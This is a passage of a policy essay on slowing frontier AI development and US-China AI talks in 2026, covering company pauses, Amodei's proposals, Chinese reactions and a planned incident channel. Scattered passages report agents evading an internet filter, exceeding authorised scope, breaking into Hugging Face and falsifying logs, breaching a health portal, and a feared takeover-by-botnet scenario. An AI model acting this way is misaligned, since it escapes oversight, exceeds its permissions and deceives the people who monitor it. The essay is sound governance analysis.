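But both companies paused some of their work later that year. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused more of its work in September after an agent in a training run got around a filter that restricted its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

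On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also paused releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, reports that no incident caused the delay and that Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

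These pauses are evidence against a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody would stop first. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new laws. Anthropic's postponement is somewhat better evidence of restraint, since no accident forced it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay could use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead.

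Companies kept releasing new models despite the pauses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, published the week Anthropic first sold shares to the public, that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-November. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they meant to slow their work, not stop it, according to a CNBC report relayed by Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said slowing down had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, which is plausible, but the disadvantage was too small to take it out of the race.

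### Scientists and campaigners

Calls for restraint also came from outside the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont arranged for leading AI scientists from the United States and China to discuss the risks together. His Senate office's notice of the event, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, starts from the same worry as Hinton's, that the people building AI admit they may not be able to control it. American voters can learn from such a panel that Chinese scientists share the fear, but not what the Chinese leadership would do about it.

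In July, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for a grim 2025 forecast, made a more specific proposal. Its researchers think people can only slow superintelligence, not prevent it, and want to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would mean holding rivals back for about fourteen years, probably much longer than inspectors could enforce a cap on training. An open letter called Pacing the Frontier also appeared in July, and Amodei used its title for his own plan.

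### Amodei's plan and its treatment of China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which their models become more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his guess, and it assumes that companies make agents much more capable without making them better behaved.

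Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of those early models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the objection, missing from the race models, that a pause achieves nothing unless someone does useful safety work during it.

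He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

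Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings. The second step might break antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei asked the government for an exemption.

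Infobae objects that Anthropic promised only to let others watch it, and that any actual slowing depended on someone else. The criticism was fair in September, but Anthropic later answered part of it by deciding to postpone training. The third-party evaluators could tell each American company whether the others were keeping their promises. They would reassure Beijing less, because it has no particular reason to trust an American non-profit.

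For the third step, Amodei suggested an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties and thought barely possible. SALT was easier to verify, because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. This limit would govern which model does which research on a laboratory's own computers, which outsiders would find even harder to check than the size of a training run.

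In the essay, he also wanted tighter curbs on Chinese AI companies to preserve the American lead, because he thought a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world (The Straits Times, *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). In an earlier paper about how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic had likewise argued that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for the Communist Party to catch up.

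The two halves of the plan fit together from an American point of view. If companies can slow down only when they have a lead, as Anthropic's February policy implies, then curbs on China give American companies room to slow down. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. But that promise gives Chinese leaders a reason to refuse, because they would have to accept limits while their rival stayed ahead and kept them short of chips, on terms much like the Baruch Plan's.

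Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed a slower pace. The break-in and the speed of progress had led some commercial rivals to agree, at least publicly.

### The essays of November

The warnings became more urgent in November, after METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. In *AI #194*, Zvi quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as saying there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Scientific American reported that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid.

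Two days later Alexandr Wang, who runs AI development at Meta and had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* the year before, published an essay called *Superintelligence is Arriving*. He argued that models are already intelligent enough to outperform people in nearly every field, but lack specialised know-how, practical connections to other systems, and experiments. He expects models to automate AI research soon because he considers it much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.

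Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits or was a thousand times more capable than they are. He called it "lazy" thinking for colleagues to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe, and he rejected a "handover" of society to AI. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the essay at length.

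He was vaguer about what to do. He wrote that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. The next day he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted every laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve customers instead of for self-improvement (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)). A company can do that and still use more computing power for self-improvement every year, because its total keeps growing.

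Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded to Wang by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

On 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, Amodei published a second part of his essay with five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, not only before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The most original proposal was a speed limit on AI self-improvement.

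He described this limit as a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use it to develop future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. This would give people time to study each model before it was used to build the next.

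A waiting period of this kind limits how many times a year the cycle can repeat. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six, while Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. The rule doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last. American companies would lose less than two or three months of progress per model, because their older models could continue to do research during the wait. That loss still matters if Chinese companies, which are 6 to 12 months behind, face no such rule.

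Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which its good practices put pressure on other companies to match them. His evidence is that job candidates tell rival firms which practice made them choose Anthropic. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei would presumably answer that candidates and customers pay more attention to the leader, but candidates could still tell rival firms why they chose Anthropic if it were slightly behind.

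Altman also published an essay on 30 November. OpenAI had meanwhile released figures on how its models' perplexity had changed over time and suggested that other companies do the same, to help people judge how fast AI was advancing (Zvi, in *AI #197*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A shared measure would help rivals set a limit on the pace of development, but perplexity is a poor guide to skills that a model acquires in later training, such as hacking, and each company would be reporting its own score.

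### Trump and Sacks

President Trump rejected the slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising things that would not happen (News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026)). He accepted that the government could impose some guardrails but gave no details. At the White House on 29 September, he said the race with China would have only a winner and a loser, and questioned whether there could be a second place (MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026)).

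If Trump means that literally, it resembles the winner-takes-all case in the race models, where a pause is hardest to sustain. But this is an assumption about the technology, and he offered no evidence for it. He also said that winning would help address the risks (ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026)). This is closer to Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead, though again without the promise of caution.

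Trump became slightly less dismissive in November. At a summit in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA. He still opposed international regulation.

David Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission or that their motives were entirely selfless. Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, which cites The Washington Post, adds that he thought the companies could be liable if their products caused a major cyberattack. Sacks was right that a single company can slow down without permission, as Anthropic did, but an agreement among competitors may be illegal without the exemption that Amodei wanted.

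Sacks's advice is also hard to reconcile with Trump's objection. If slowing down would let China win, it would do so whether the leading American companies chose to slow down or were forced to. An administration that believed this should have asked them not to slow down.

Some Americans argue that safety rules would not make the country lose its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's and growing. The Korea Times' figures imply only a fivefold advantage, but even that would leave some room for safety tests, though perhaps not for a long pause.

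### Beijing and the Hong Kong forum

The Chinese government responded to Amodei within days. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interests. The state-owned newspaper China Daily called the proposals "self-serving" and accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", and it saw the call for a slowdown as a new way to hold China back after chip restrictions had failed.

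Chinese experts who spoke to the Global Times, another state newspaper, went further. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported their claim that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to stop were both trying to contain China. On this view, no position an American takes on the pace of AI could count as sincere. A government that reasons this way can't learn anything from what the other side says, so the two sides can't establish common belief through speeches.

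But Chinese officials did acknowledge the danger. In June Premier Li Qiang had warned of "losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if regulation failed to keep up (The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*). China released its framework, which warned about recursive self-improvement, on 14 September, the same day as the China Daily editorial. The editorial ended by calling for China and the United States to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

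Chinese specialists gave a fuller reply at a forum in Hong Kong after the essays of 30 November, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Free Press Journal. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He did not think regulators should hold back progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

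Gao's exception is bigger than it sounds, because it covers the systems that Hinton fears. It is also close to the position of Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, who had just called for an end to the development of uncontrollable AI, according to 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026). But it is hard to tell which systems belong in that group. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. If he is right, a government has to slow down all the most advanced models for long enough to test them, because it can't pick out the dangerous ones beforehand. This is roughly what Amodei proposed.

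Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. The comparison supports slowing down more than he intended. Regulators keep a new airliner out of service until it has passed its tests, however strong the demand, and they can learn from crashes because a crash doesn't threaten everyone.

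Gong also said that AI is an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable natural force. But people can lose control of what they build. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread much further than he expected and disabled thousands of computers.

### Denying the danger and distrusting the messenger

Only a few of these replies deny the danger. Trump did when he spoke of things that would not happen, and Gong came close. New incidents can provide evidence against this objection. The break-in at Hugging Face already refutes part of it, because a large group of agents cooperated against their makers' wishes, but it doesn't show whether a more capable group could escape for good.

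Most of the other critics distrust the people who call for restraint. China Daily suspects them of an American plot, as Sacks and many American conservatives do of a commercial one. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan attack, points out that Anthropic had just sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It alleges that the outside evaluators Amodei favours are too close to his company to be independent. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, worried about the regulators. He said Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that costly rules would let established companies shut out new ones.

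More incidents will not satisfy these critics, since a company with selfish motives would cite them too. The critics would need to see the people who issue warnings give something up. The clearest example is Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September because he thought the industry was gambling with people's lives, and who later pledged to donate his shares. Anthropic's six weeks are a weaker sign, because the company had released a new model earlier that month. The evaluators will become a stronger sign if they publish something damaging and Anthropic leaves it in.

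A selfish motive is less reason to doubt the warning than to doubt the remedy. Someone can believe Amodei about the danger and still suspect that Anthropic will write rules that favor itself, or that a plan to preserve the American lead will serve American interests. Critics in Beijing and Washington have their own interests. A country that is behind and a president who has promised to win both benefit from dismissing calls to slow down.

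### Why both capitals refuse

Trump's main reason for not slowing down is China. Chinese critics mostly say that the American proposal is a trick to keep China behind and that China needs to develop, not that China must keep going because America might win. Each refusal makes the other more reasonable, since American officials can quote Gao on development and Chinese officials can quote Trump on winning.

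The leading American companies were in a similar position, and they came closer to agreement. Unlike the two governments, they operate under the same laws, employ people who move between them and can invite the same evaluators. They were also close to equal, so none of them would have lost much from a slowdown that held them all where they were.

A freeze would affect the two countries unequally. In the worked example, mutual restraint was worth 6 to each state. Suppose its value falls to 3, but only for the state that is behind, because that state expects to stay behind. With the other numbers unchanged, the leader is no longer tempted to race against a restrained rival once the danger passes 13.3 percent, but the state behind is tempted until the danger reaches 23.3 percent. Between those figures, the state behind would break a mutual slowdown that the leader would keep.

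The two governments could therefore agree about the danger and still not agree to slow down. An American offer would have to give China a stronger incentive to slow down, for example by sharing other discoveries, as in Stafford and Trager's model. The tighter curbs on Chinese companies that Amodei wants at the same time would weaken that incentive.

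## 2026: what the official talks produced

While companies and scientists argued about slowing AI development, the American and Chinese governments negotiated narrower measures. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a line for warnings about serious incidents. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. These agreements don't limit what AI either country can build.

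### Beijing, May

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, confirmed this on 19 May without giving a date, an agenda or any names, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent was more specific about the purpose, telling CNBC during the visit that the two governments would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, Malay Mail reported. This is one of the easier common interests, but it would require different changes from the two countries. American companies keep their best models closed, so they would mainly need better protection against theft. The many Chinese companies that publish their best models would have to stop publishing the most capable ones.

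Some of the leaders' reasons for agreeing had little to do with AI. The Heritage Foundation (2026) observed that both sides prioritized preserving their fragile 2025 economic truce, and that the summit changed nothing structural in the relationship. An AI dialogue was an easy way to show that relations were improving. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that either leader feared losing control of AI.

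In June, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. Tian's *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* describes this as one of Beijing's clearest statements yet of how AI fits into the relationship.

The two governments needed four months to arrange a first session. In July, Reuters reported that it would take place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and would be the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If each side treats a request for talks as a sign of weakness, neither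 will want to make one, and that reluctance could undermine an emergency line.

### September: AI joins the trade talks

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. They discussed AI, tariffs and critical minerals for several hours, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

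China's Commerce Ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same round also covered tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils. The ministry later said that Bessent and He, who lead the economic talks, would also lead the AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

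This arrangement fixes one weakness of the 2024 Geneva talks, whose delegations had little power over AI companies and no institution to continue their work. Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders, and the trade agenda gives them reasons to keep meeting. Neither is an AI expert, though, and the arrangement ties the dialogue to a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue loses the people who run it.

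### The two texts of September

Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September and said there that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

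The White House published its account of the results late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
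| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| What it is for | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The incident channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

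The two governments' versions are worded so similarly that officials must have negotiated the text together. That is progress since Geneva, where each government used its statement to complain about the other. In both versions, the two sides have still only agreed to set up the incident channel.

The most visible difference is the name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reports that China's Foreign Ministry replied on 26 September that it valued and respected the American term. Someone who read "SI incidents" literally could argue that the channel covers only systems far more capable than people. But the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the difference probably doesn't matter.

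The dates also differ slightly. On a strict reading, a meeting in late October would satisfy the White House's wording but not China's. The following Monday, China's Commerce Ministry restated the deadline as the end of November.

The two sides also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

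On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to govern AI together with Xi, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (reported by the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*).

### What the incident channel leaves open

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither government has said which incidents would call for a warning. Experts who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

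The incidents of 2026 show why this choice matters. The break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold, because American systems were the target, but not Chan's, because it did little damage. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, Triolo's rule would not have required Washington to tell Beijing, although the same agent could as easily have entered a Chinese portal.

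It is also unclear who would answer the line. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would need to reach both technical staff and leaders, because an engineer who can judge whether an agent has escaped cannot order a military command to stand down. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't identify the staff or explain what would happen after an alert.

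The governments also have not said what a warning must contain. They would depend on companies for most of the information, so Triolo thinks each country first needs a domestic rule requiring its leading companies to report serious incidents. Companies may not know everything themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Calling the incident an accident would not be enough, because a government that had ordered an attack would say the same. To be believed, a government would probably have to reveal where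 the agent was running and how to block it, which could expose security flaws that its own spies hoped to use.

Chinese officials have asked for more detail than Americans have. On 2 October a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV quoted someone involved in the negotiations who said time had been very short in September and listed what China wanted to discuss next. China wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also wanted to place AI governance in a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a say.

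These are the right questions, and a government that saw the channel as only a gesture would have little reason to raise them. But Beijing also has a selfish reason to want strict rules. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so a duty to report would have fallen mostly on Washington. China's interest will be easier to judge when a Chinese company has an embarrassing incident to report.

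### Why earlier crisis lines went unanswered

The United States and China already have emergency lines. They agreed on one between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008, but the United States has had difficulty getting anyone in Beijing to answer.

In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon blown off course, while Washington said it was spying. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its Defence Ministry said a few days later that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

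American officials think rivals need a crisis line most when relations are bad. Chinese officials have often treated contact as a part of the relationship that they can withdraw to show displeasure. In August 2022, for example, they cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Chinese strategists have also argued that a reliable line would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China.

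The Chinese system also delays answers. A general or minister can't say much before the party leadership has decided on a position, so whoever takes a call in the first hours of a crisis has no instructions. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to find an official who would talk to him.

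An AI channel might do better because a country whose system had escaped would want to call the other, and the other would want the information. The balloon incident does not fit that expectation. Beijing said the balloon's entry was an accident but refused to discuss it with the country whose airspace it had entered, and Washington did not believe the explanation.

AI also leaves less time, because an agent that copies itself between computers could do its damage in minutes, long before a Chinese official got permission to answer the phone. The channel is likely to be more useful afterwards, when a government that has been attacked is deciding whether to retaliate.

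Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk routinely. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour with routine messages. Washington and Beijing could similarly report small incidents to each other, which would also show whether the line worked before a crisis.

### Shenzhen, November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next meeting to help the two countries avoid misunderstandings and to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the first cooperation of the kind Matt Sheehan calls safety in parallel.

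Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about Iran, trade and farm exports. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

The main news about AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that under an understanding between the two leaders, people must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

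VOA noted that no written statement contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says Xinhua reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese Foreign Ministry used similar language and mentioned no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or he may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent interpreted generously.

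Bessent has described the agreement inconsistently, at one point as covering any military decision and at another as covering the launch of a major military operation. The broad version would require a person to take part in every choice of a target, while the narrow one would let a general approve a campaign and leave software to choose the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

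The Lima promise of 2024 was narrower, since it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments confirmed it. They gave up almost nothing by doing so. They would give up more under a general rule for military AI, because armies want AI partly to act faster than the enemy, and waiting for a person takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought this advantage. He supports the understanding but warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

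The narrow version might still survive, because leaders usually want to decide for themselves whether to start a war. The broad version would probably fail as soon as one side believed the other had automated its air defences.

### The November exchange

In the September texts, the two sides had promised another exchange in November. United Daily News reported that they had confirmed 27 November as the date, but no other report at hand supports this. In early December the South China Morning Post said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. According to The Free Press Journal, it also said that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit.

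The officials may have met without announcing it. If they did not meet, both governments missed a deadline they had published two months earlier.

The two governments had opportunities to end this silence. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agriculture working group met in Beijing after the summit, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. Farm sales can offer Trump quick benefits, particularly after his party's losses in the midterm elections, and the two countries know what they are buying and selling. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that both sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy.

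Experts had told VOA that even an initial exchange of information in November about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would show that the governments were serious. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would also have to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and the expiring truce.

### Chips, copying and access

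Meanwhile, the American government was tightening its restrictions on Chinese AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centers abroad and increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. The rental rule closed a gap in the older controls, which restricted buying chips more strictly than using them remotely.

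According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and drafted the rule that the Commerce Department issued. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, was therefore also partly responsible for the newest restriction on Chinese AI. The talks and the rule can look like sensible parts of one policy in Washington, but they give people in Beijing a reason to think that Americans talk about safety while trying to stop China from catching up.

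The controls still let Chinese buyers get Nvidia's H200 with a licence, but Bessent said they were ordering few because China wants to build its own chips. That trend could make an agreement harder to check, because outsiders would have much more trouble counting the output of a large Chinese chip industry than that of today's few foreign factories.

Accusations of copying also make cooperation harder. Before the May summit, the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and the release of Kimi K3 in the summer set off another dispute. An American company that believes its competitors are copying its models will be reluctant to tell them how it tests those models, even if doing so would make everyone safer.

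In June foreign users briefly lost access to Anthropic's models. The suspension showed other countries that they could lose access to an American model without warning, a risk they don't face with an open-weight model they have already downloaded. Xi appealed to this worry the following month when he told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

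### Whether to trade safety for chips

Both governments have so far kept chips out of the AI dialogue. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said after the September session that the AI discussion had not covered export controls. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had recommended this in May, telling AFP that separate meetings about chips might create a better atmosphere (published in Malay Mail). Sheehan also wants to keep the two subjects apart.

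This works for incident warnings and for sharing tests because both countries benefit from them directly, so neither should need to offer the other concessions. If China refused to warn the United States about an escaped agent unless it received chips, Washington could reasonably doubt that China took the danger seriously.

A mutual slowdown is different, because the country that is behind would be agreeing to stay behind. In the earlier example, mutual restraint was worth 3 to that country, but at a 15 percent danger of catastrophe it could expect 5.5 from racing against a restrained rival, so it would need compensation worth 2.5. The leader would still gain after giving that much, since mutual restraint is worth 6 to it and mutual racing only 1.25. At a 20 percent danger, the compensation needed falls to 1. A separate safety dialogue can help reduce the compensation needed by convincing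 both sides that the danger is real, but it can't provide that compensation.

Offering China chips in return for an agreement would be risky, because the United States could not take them back if China broke the agreement, and China could use them in the AI race. Renting out computing power in American-controlled data centers would be safer because the owner can cut off access, but China would value it less for the same reason. The November rule also closed off much of this option. Medicines or energy technology developed with AI would be less risky to offer, but it is doubtful that Beijing would give up a strategic technology for them.

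Neither government seems close to such a bargain. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. He thinks Trump agreed to the talks out of confidence that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, that confidence also gives Trump little reason to offer anything in return for restraint.

### The other forums

Governments discussed AI in so many places outside the bilateral talks that it is easy to overestimate how much they agreed on. None of the results obliges anyone to limit a frontier model.

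At the military summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of non-binding principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China still declined to endorse them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. In November, Bessent described something close to what both powers had refused to endorse in February, so either they had changed their minds or they preferred an unwritten promise.

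Later that month India hosted the successor to the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which was easy to accept because it dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether.

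A United Nations General Assembly resolution in August 2025 created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is open to all member states, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only civilian AI, and neither can impose rules. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

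The panel could help with common belief, as the International AI Safety Report has done, by giving Chinese and American officials another assessment that neither government wrote. The American vote makes that less likely, because officials in Washington will find it hard to rely on a panel that their own government tried to block.

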